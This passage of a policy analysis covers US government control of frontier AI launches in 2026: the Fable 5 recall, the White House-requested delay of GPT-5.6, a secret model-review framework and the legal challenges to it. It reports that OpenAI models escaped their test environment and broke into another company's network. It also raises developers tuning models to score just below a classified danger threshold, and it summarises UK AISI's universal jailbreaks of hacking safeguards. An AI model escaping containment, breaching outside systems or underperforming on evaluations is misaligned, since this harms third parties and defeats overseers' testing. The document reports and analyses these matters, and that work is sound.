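The terms of Fable's return are better evidence of the standard than either side's statements that Friday. Officials accepted a fix that blocked one technique almost every time, even though the company openly expected people to find others. No developer would have to stop launching models to meet that standard, but it might have to fix a flaw quickly when officials point it out, and annoy some customers in the process.

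The government had a reasonable security case for a short pause. Anthropic had argued in April that such hacking ability was too dangerous to offer the public without better safeguards. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and within two days of the launch a major company had reported a way to bypass some of them. On Friday afternoon officials could not know how much further the technique would go. Suspending a hosted model for a few days is reversible, unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid. Anthropic had spent months warning about these dangers, so it had weak grounds for refusing even a temporary suspension.

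That argument gets weaker with each day of the ban. Checking whether older models could produce the same results should have taken days, not weeks, and if they could, the recall protected nobody while those models stayed on sale. Some officials also seemed to be judging Anthropic's manner as much as its model, which a developer can't test for before a launch. People familiar with the administration's thinking complained to Politico and Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and one suggested that a change of attitude might settle the matter.

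### A threat that officials could now point to

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the directive before a House committee in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such work belonged to CAISI. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and said no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

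Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. His answer in effect supplied the penalty that the order lacked. HSF Kramer had already questioned how voluntary the process was, and a person familiar with the events had told Axios in June that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would no longer defy the White House.

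Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Officials used export law only because asking had failed. They could get the chief executive of a single American company on the phone within about an hour, and he still did not give them what they wanted. The threat of export law is more useful to officials than using it again, because they would have to take another American model away from its customers for weeks, anger allies and perhaps lose in court. They therefore had their own reasons to want the next developer to agree before it launched.

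## June and July 2026: OpenAI limits a launch at the government's request

The next model to worry officials was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to limit the launch before any customer had access. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Commerce directive of June 12. The White House had already seen what the model could do.

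GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, at half the price; and Luna, the cheapest. In UK AISI's tests, Sol completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network, in seven of ten attempts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in six. Sol did not complete a second simulation, in which every machine had antivirus software, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" ability, and that they were treating every model of that calibre this way.

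### From the request to the public launch

The request came from ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nobody has published its text or its date, but OpenAI had agreed to it by Wednesday, June 24. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that day that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. Altman also discussed the model that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the Commerce directive twelve days earlier. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In a memo on Thursday, Altman told staff he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

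OpenAI opened the preview on Friday, June 26, to roughly 20 customers, which it did not name, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Customers could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that the models were also available through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. They could not share how the White House reached its decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The executives expected to add more customers the following week, including some abroad.

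CAISI then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions, a source told Axios. On Tuesday, July 7, the same source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. That night OpenAI announced that it was "expanding preview access globally now" and would launch on Thursday, according to Hall's *OpenAI shares update on GPT-5.6 availability after holding back release*. OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9.

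The public therefore waited thirteen days longer than the first partners. OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying the public release at the White House's request, but it has never said when it would otherwise have launched. If it had planned to launch to everyone on June 26, the request delayed the public release by all thirteen days. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human attackers before the public launch. It might have done some of that testing before launching anyway, so the request may have caused a shorter delay.

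### Three descriptions of the same arrangement

OpenAI's public statement, Altman's remarks to staff and the White House's denial differ over who made the decisions.

| Description | Who chose the first customers | Who chose the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, June 26 | OpenAI started with a small group at the government's request, and shared the partners' participation with officials | OpenAI, which hoped to launch "in the coming weeks" |
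| Altman's memo to staff, June 25 | The government, "approving access customer by customer" | Not stated, though he hoped for a general release about two weeks later if all went well |
| White House official, July 7 | The company, because the scope of a release is its own decision | The company, with no permission "required or granted" |

OpenAI chose its public wording carefully. It may have shared its customer list only to keep officials informed, or officials may have approved each customer, with the power to turn one down. The executives' account of a list and some feedback fits either possibility. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said whether officials ever objected to a customer and whether OpenAI then dropped it.

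Altman's version is probably closest to what happened. OpenAI said in its announcement that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, which would be an odd complaint if the company had been free to pick its own customers. The White House also didn't correct the story on June 26, when several news organisations reported that officials were approving customers. It said only that it was working with developers on "shared approaches" to the challenges of the technology. It issued its firm denial eleven days later, in response to the words "green light".

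Altman and the White House each had reasons to describe the arrangement as they did. Altman was explaining an unwelcome delay to his employees, and it helped him to attribute the delay to the government. The White House was defending an order, signed five weeks earlier, that ruled out compulsory licences. The White House's denial is right about the law but hard to accept as a description of how OpenAI decided, because the company said publicly that it would have preferred a different launch.

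### What thirteen days achieved

OpenAI published a safety report, which it calls a system card, at the start of the preview and another at the public launch. It judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in the first, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and sufficient for everyone in the second. The differences between the two cards are the best public evidence of what happened between the preview and the launch.

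The most important addition describes UK AISI's attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI gave the British testers information a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks suspicious conversations, and instant feedback on which messages its filters had flagged. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing attacks on them. The testers often developed a jailbreak within hours, and using it did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

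OpenAI also reported in July that four private testing organisations had attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and that it had dealt with everything they found before the launch. It said Sol's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. They also interfered with harmless work more often, so OpenAI let users send a blocked request to a weaker model instead. Individuals with special access for security work would have to turn on stronger account protection to keep that access.

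Not all of this resulted from the delay. The private testers had started on June 3, three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI's large automated search for jailbreaks also came earlier. The best jailbreak it found at first let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but OpenAI had cut this to zero by June 26. OpenAI has not given dates for UK AISI's rounds, although it mentions them only in its July account of the safeguards. On one measure, the safeguards hardly changed. In OpenAI's tests on a set of difficult conversations, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk hacking conversations in June and 80.6% in July.

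Far less is known about the American tests, which the government had presumably wanted the time to run. OpenAI's July report contains no results from CAISI. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and it has released no results of its own. CAISI may have found serious flaws that OpenAI quietly fixed, or nothing that UK AISI had missed.

No defensive work from the preview has been documented either. Anthropic's Glasswing partners reported thousands of flaws, but nobody has published a flaw that the GPT-5.6 partners found or fixed in those thirteen days. Without the partners' names, outsiders can't tell how many of them ran important systems. The model could have helped them. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, used Sol to find previously unknown flaws, including one that let users with read-only access to a widely used database change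 or delete its contents. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether anyone had fixed that flaw by July 9.

In June, US officials had demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 over a technique that Anthropic considered narrow. In July, OpenAI launched a model on which UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round, an apparently more serious weakness. If US officials had seen those findings, which neither side has confirmed, they accepted promptly made repairs and did not require unbreakable safeguards. They had let Fable 5 return on much the same terms a week earlier. OpenAI may have had an easier time largely because it agreed to wait when asked.

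### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

To tell lawful persuasion from coercion under the First Amendment, courts look at the circumstances, and polite wording does not settle the matter.

The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), began with a Rhode Island commission that tried to keep objectionable books away from young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore public officers' thinly veiled threats of prosecution. A request from officials can therefore be illegal even when they have no formal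 power to enforce it.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court restated the test, under which a plaintiff must show that an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The New York regulator in that case had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices drew on four considerations that lower courts had used, none of them decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

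The government would have the stronger argument over GPT-5.6 on wording and consequences. No report of the request mentions a threat, and OpenAI described its own position as voluntary. A judge would have little evidence of a threat unless a lawsuit uncovered a message in which an official mentioned what had happened to Anthropic.

ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy don't regulate AI developers, but Lutnick holds export powers, and he spoke to Altman while the launch was under discussion. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that his department had claimed broad authority over access to models, although the June order gave it only a consultative role in designing the tests. OpenAI had just seen him use that authority. Fable 5 was still offline when Altman told his staff about the preview.

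There is some evidence that OpenAI felt pressured. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it expected its customers to be worse off if it refused. A person familiar with the company's thinking told WIRED that OpenAI was unhappy about the delay but believed it would be temporary. But OpenAI could have been unhappy without having been threatened, and it may have agreed simply because it valued good relations with the government.

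Timing alone would probably not be enough to prove coercion. If it were, officials who had taken action against one company could not safely ask its competitors for anything for months afterwards. But the sooner a request follows such an action, and the more the same people are involved in both, the less an official needs to say to convey a threat. Here the request came less than two weeks after the action, and Lutnick was involved in both. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether there was a threat. Even if it found one, OpenAI would still have to show that the threat was aimed at speech.

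### Is launching a model speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model. A developer could begin its argument with *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. That case also concerned export controls, which applied to encryption software. A developer also decides, through training, what its model will say and refuse to say, and customers have an interest in receiving the answers.

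The government could answer that it was concerned with what GPT-5.6 can do to a computer network, not with the opinions it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but allowed a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected films, because the ban targeted what the program did. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, that a chatbot's output is speech.

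Under the approach in *Corley*, the government would have a stronger case for limiting some uses of GPT-5.6 than others. Officials have good reason to worry about working attacks on software, but their request also kept the public from using the model to draft an essay or check a tax form, and it covered Terra and Luna as well as Sol. Even when the government regulates function, it may not restrict much more speech than it needs to. OpenAI could have argued that its filters were a narrower remedy because they blocked hacking requests and let other conversations through. Officials would have replied that they had not finished testing those filters.

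### Who could sue, and why OpenAI did not

OpenAI had the clearest right to sue, because officials had made the request to it directly. Customers who wanted the model would have found it harder to sue because of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), where two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the claim without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs could not trace the removals to the government, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts with officials. They also failed to show that officials were likely to cause them similar harm in the near future.

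A customer kept waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had a stronger case on the first point, since OpenAI had announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. But government lawyers could have quoted the same announcement, in which OpenAI attributed its "phased release" partly to uncertainty about how people might use such a capable model. On the second point, the customer would have had to show that officials would probably delay another model it wanted, because anyone could use GPT-5.6 by the time a judge could hear the case.

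Damages would also have been hard to recover. The Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over retaliation against their speech, and lower courts would probably apply the same reasoning to coercion. A successful plaintiff could at most expect a court to declare the request unlawful or forbid officials to repeat it. The gun-rights group in *Vullo* could seek damages because it sued a state official, but an appeals court granted her immunity in 2025.

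OpenAI had little to gain from a case like that. It expected to launch within weeks, and it was helping the administration design the process that would apply to its next model, so it would have been suing the people it was negotiating with. Lutnick might also have answered a refusal with an export directive, which would have done far more damage than the request. OpenAI also had less competitive reason to fight than usual, because Anthropic's Fable 5 did not return until July 1, only about a week before GPT-5.6's public launch. A developer would be more likely to sue if officials delayed its launch for months with no end in sight, or favoured a competitor.

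### Sacks and the competition with China

David Sacks, who then co-led a council that advises the president on science and technology, objected that the limits departed from President Trump's AI strategy. He had also opposed the June order before it was signed. Trump had declared a year earlier that America was in a global AI race and should win it by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks wrote after the request to OpenAI, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

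Sacks could point to two security evaluations that, according to Axios, had found that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Use of Chinese open-weight models was also rising quickly because they were cheap. American officials cannot ask a Chinese developer to wait, and if attackers can download a comparable model from China, holding back an American one mostly deprives the people who would use it for defence. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, made a similar complaint about the action against Anthropic, telling reporters that it was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration really wanted to beat China.

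Businesses also worried about what would come next. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that developers had improved their models quickly because each kept trying to overtake the others. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the limits "hugely bearish" for investors. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but found it hard to build a business around "a moving target".

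National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office had made the request, later defended the administration's general approach, though not in direct reply to Sacks. He told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that officials wanted defenders to have the technology as quickly and widely as possible but had "specific security concerns", CyberScoop (2026) reported. At another conference, he said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop. He also spoke of a race, warning that a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up, and he saw keeping the technology away from adversaries as part of winning.

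Much of this disagreement depends on how far Chinese developers were behind in hacking ability. If they had caught up, as the evaluations cited by Axios indicated, a delay in Washington gained almost no time. If they were still several months behind, a two-week delay used up only a small part of the American lead and might have been worth it. Sacks accepted part of the security case. On a podcast quoted by ABC News, he accused Anthropic of frightening officials about Mythos but conceded that there was "some truth to it".

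Cairncross' argument also depends on somebody using the delay. Project Glasswing suggests that a limited release can help, but it eventually had about 200 partners, and they had months. The GPT-5.6 preview began with about 20 customers and lasted less than two weeks. His reply is therefore a better defence of long, well-organised head starts than of this delay.

Sacks' objection is similarly weak when applied to GPT-5.6 alone, because thirteen days could hardly decide a contest between two countries. It is stronger against repeated requests, because customers and investors plan around delays they expect as well as those that have happened. CyberScoop wrote that the White House "keeps changing its line" on whether and how to limit releases, which makes planning even harder. China might impose limits too. Its authorities had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access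 to the country's most advanced models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*. Such restrictions would leave foreign customers who were tired of waiting for American models with fewer Chinese alternatives.

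## July to October 2026: an unpublished procedure and a list of approved users

On July 17, 2026, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which organisations could use new frontier models first, citing two people familiar with the matter. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints the story. Anthropic had given early access through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. One source said the government would in future have to explicitly approve the partners in such programmes. The White House had also just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find and fix software flaws. A source expected it to put the White House in charge of approving access.

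A White House official repeated that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part in tests and meetings voluntarily. The official said that companies alone decide the "timing and scope" of a launch, but did not directly address who would pick the early users, although "scope" could include that.

Officials already had much of the power that CNBC described as passing from developers to the government. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos Preview, attached another list to the letter that let Mythos 5 return, and given OpenAI feedback on its first GPT-5.6 customers. CNBC's sources described a standing rule in place of these separate interventions.

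### The framework that companies saw on August 4

The June order had given agencies until August 1 to write a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft in late July and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

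The next day, ONCD hosted a closed meeting at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees, and other reports add Google. Just before the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. This is compatible with the earlier reports if three of the four companies had commented on a draft but had not received the final text.

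Journalists disagree about what the companies did at the meeting. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present "agreed to the proposed arrangement", but did not quote a company or say who had described the agreement. Forlini wrote that they reviewed "the current draft", that it was unclear whether the text was final, and that some suggested another event. Semafor's sources described a briefing at which officials said they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in August to promote it. The evidence for a briefing is good, but the evidence for an agreement is much weaker. Even a company that did agree would still be formally free to withhold its next model.

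People familiar with the meeting have described some of the contents. According to Nolan, these include the following:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. One source said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- A developer may submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials want a version as close to launch-ready as possible, not an early checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through development.
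- Submitted models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail.
- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review together.

By asking for a launch-ready model, officials can see how well its safeguards work, which they could not do with the stripped-down versions that CAISI had often tested. But they receive the model when the developer has the least time to change anything.

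Axios reported another rule, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but it is unclear which employees this covers. Nolan took it to mean the developer's staff. If so, the review would also restrict how a company uses its unreleased model internally, which no earlier request is known to have done. But the June order told agencies to set rules on insider risk for the period when the government has access, so the rule may apply to government employees.

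高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared the lead. All three had taken part in the calls to Anthropic in June. The June order leaves the director of the NSA to decide which models are covered. A developer seeking to launch a model could therefore need an answer from four people, and an official who disagrees with that answer could appeal to the others.

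The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Two people who attended the meeting, quoted in Yicai, made the slightly weaker claim that officials said they would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being. The June order had defined covered models by their hacking ability, so the exemption for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled after release, appears to come from the framework.

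### What trusted partners gain

A trusted partner gets a head start on repairing its systems and time to build products around a new model while its competitors wait. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and described widespread confusion about how the programme worked.

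De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had access in early August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She called the list an industrial policy without accountability, and expected researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to have no standing to negotiate a place on it.

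Little is known about how companies tried to join. Under the June order, a developer and the government choose partners together, so an applicant could presumably approach either. The developer used to be the obvious one to approach, but if CNBC's sources were right, an applicant would now also have to persuade officials, without knowing what they were looking for.

It was also unclear whether a company approved to use one developer's model was approved to use another's. Nobody had explained whether foreign organisations could qualify, although many of the Glasswing partners were abroad, and nobody had said how a partner could lose its place or whether it would be given a reason.

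Critics feared that officials would use this discretion to reward friends. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. In the other, the president holds back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested, release its own. Conner also worried that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release.

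Conner did not report that any of this had happened. His evidence was the administration's treatment of companies it disliked, including the supply chain label it had put on Anthropic. He accepted that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objected that one person could restrict models in secret, without court review. Even an honest administration would find it hard to disprove such suspicions while the list stayed secret. If the partners are mostly power companies, banks and hospitals, publishing the criteria would be an easy way to answer him.

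### Reasons for secrecy

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The closest thing to an explanation came on August 3, when an official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

A better argument concerns the classified benchmark and threshold. A developer that knew both could tune a model to score just below the threshold while keeping the same skills for other uses. Knowing them could also help attackers, because a realistic hacking test is likely to resemble the weaknesses officials worry about most, and the threshold would indicate which abilities they think their defences cannot withstand.

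Some of the unclassified parts are sensitive too. A description of how the government stores submitted models could help someone steal one. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to identify which organisations have access to a powerful unreleased model, and some of those will have weaker security than the developer. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April showed that this danger is realistic. Officials may also want to revise the procedure after each review, which is easier if they don't have to defend every change in public. Wu makes a similar case for governing a new industry informally until the facts are clearer.

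These arguments justify much less secrecy than the administration has imposed. The tuning problem concerns only the benchmark and the threshold, and officials could keep those classified while publishing everything else. Officials may also share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so the companies best able to tune a model are among those most likely to learn it. Anthropic named eleven large partners in April and evidently considered the risk of naming them acceptable. Wu's argument supports revising rules quickly, but an agency can revise a published procedure too.

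### Companies outside the room

Secrecy could make the review less useful. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer, because they knew too little about the process. A developer would have to hand over its most valuable property without having read the confidentiality terms.

Accounts differ on how many smaller companies were briefed. Forlini's sources mentioned "a variety of smaller companies" at the August 4 meeting, while one of Nolan's said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Probably only a few smaller companies attended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*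 (Stan, 2026) stressed that it was the big companies that had read the rules.

Some open-weight developers were not satisfied with being exempt from the review. The exemption spares them a delay, which should help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models because the government had examined them, and companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could volunteer a model. They had some reason to worry, because a completed review might reassure buyers, as the FDA's crop consultations do, and a developer that cannot get one has nothing similar to show. The effect would depend on whether customers know which models officials have reviewed, and the administration had not said it would tell them.

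For developers inside the process, the main problem is that they cannot appeal. De Mooy argued that a company cannot meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand, and called for a written explanation, a stated way to get any restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. As far as anyone outside knows, the senior officials who run the August framework would also hear complaints about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden. That comparison is hard to test without the framework's text, but companies at least knew what they had to report under Biden's reporting duty.

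The public has the least information. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group in Washington, compared the framework to bank regulation, where auditors outside a bank need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison is fair for modern banking, but the Bank of England's informal supervision operated without such openness for decades. In a post that Forlini quoted, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organisation, wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to govern such an important technology.

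### What officials could publish without exposing the tests

Export controls are a precedent. De Mooy points out that for decades the government has published the technical limits above which they apply, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the limit and work out its obligations.

AI has no measure as convenient as key length. The closest equivalent is the amount of computation used to train a model, and earlier US proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers know this figure before training starts, which makes planning easy. But De Mooy notes that it is a poor guide to danger. More efficient methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation, and further training at the end can add abilities with little extra computation. She would use a published threshold only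 to decide which models to examine more closely, then rely on tests of what they can do.

The following table sets out what is secret and what officials could reveal, drawing mainly on her proposals.

| Part of the procedure | Status in October 2026 | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Classified | At most, the general kinds of skill they test |
| Threshold | Classified, shared with some developers | The kinds of ability that lead to a review, and the standard of evidence |
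| Length of review | 30-day maximum public, the rest withheld | When the clock starts, grounds for an extension, and what happens when time runs out |
| Outcomes and appeals | Withheld, if the framework covers them | A fixed list of possible decisions and a way to contest one |
| Trusted partners | Names and criteria withheld | The criteria, and perhaps the number of partners in each industry |
| Completed reviews | No regular reporting | Yearly totals, with the length and result of each review |

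De Mooy's most consequential proposal would let a developer launch after 30 days unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. Developers would no longer be left waiting just because nobody had told them they could go ahead. The proposal could also backfire, since nervous officials might send an export-control letter at the deadline when they would otherwise have asked for another week. Developers would then at least have a decision to challenge in court.

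Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, addresses two other weaknesses. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that the government already funds, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

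Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a company that runs part of the electricity grid, for example, could see whether it qualified. This proposal looks easier to adopt than adding assessors and would do more against favouritism, because an excluded company could point to a rule. The assessors would be good at finding technical errors but less likely to resist political pressure, since they rely on the Defense Department for much of their work. Liu accepts that adding them would take time and resources.

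### Senators, a lawsuit and a left-right coalition ask for answers

Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration on August 3, the day it announced the framework was complete. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards and legal powers any restriction is based on, which officials make the decisions, and how a company could offer evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability too dangerous to release, which had been the central dispute over Fable 5.

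The seventh question is the most relevant to informal approval. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model while raising the prospect of export controls. They also asked how officials record such demands. A written record would make it possible to tell later whether a developer volunteered a change or made it under threat. Outsiders still cannot tell this about OpenAI's or Anthropic's dealings with the government in June.

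The senators did not oppose government action, and they cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test and broke into another company's network. They worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce directive. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but a business that lost access to Fable 5 overnight would have an obvious motive to keep an alternative ready.

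The nonprofit organisation Protect Democracy sued on September 1. It had filed four requests under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies, along with similar records on Gold Eagle. After three weeks, it had received no records. ONCD had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the framework itself appeared to be unclassified, because the order classifies only the benchmarking and officials had shown the text to private companies. It asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

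The argument that officials had already shared the text is strong against a claim of classification but weaker against the law's other exemptions, which protect some commercial secrets and internal deliberations. A court could well order the framework released with parts blacked out, which would still answer many of the questions about timing and appeals.

Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details published. They argued that showing the text only to the largest companies could entrench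 those companies' models, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, the coalition's press release, overstated the framework's role by calling it the only federal check on models before launch. CAISI also had testing agreements with five developers. Those agreements were unpublished too, and officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public could not follow either process.

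The administration had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News (2026). It remained unreleased on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about it again in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare. He asked which models the framework covers, whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments, and who has access to the text.

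Allied governments had reason to ask whether the framework bars them from the most powerful models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking allies from those models, and in September officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers. The September request may mean that the framework contains no such ban, since officials would have had less need to ask if it did. Officials may instead have been reminding the companies of a term they had already seen. The answer also matters to American users, because OpenAI used the British testers' reports to strengthen the safeguards on GPT-5.6.

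## September to December 2026: launches under the framework

From September to November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched models that seem to fit the August framework's description of closed models with state-of-the-art abilities. It is unclear whether officials reviewed any of them under the framework, and the best public evidence of government testing comes from Britain. The clearest delay of the period appears to have been OpenAI's own choice.

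### OpenAI slows its own launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. To test this, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took less than 12 hours to break into the operating system.

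OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing once it realised that the model might reach this level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. It then released the model in stages, starting with organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the early businesses were meant to use the time to address vulnerabilities. Neither article mentions a request from officials.

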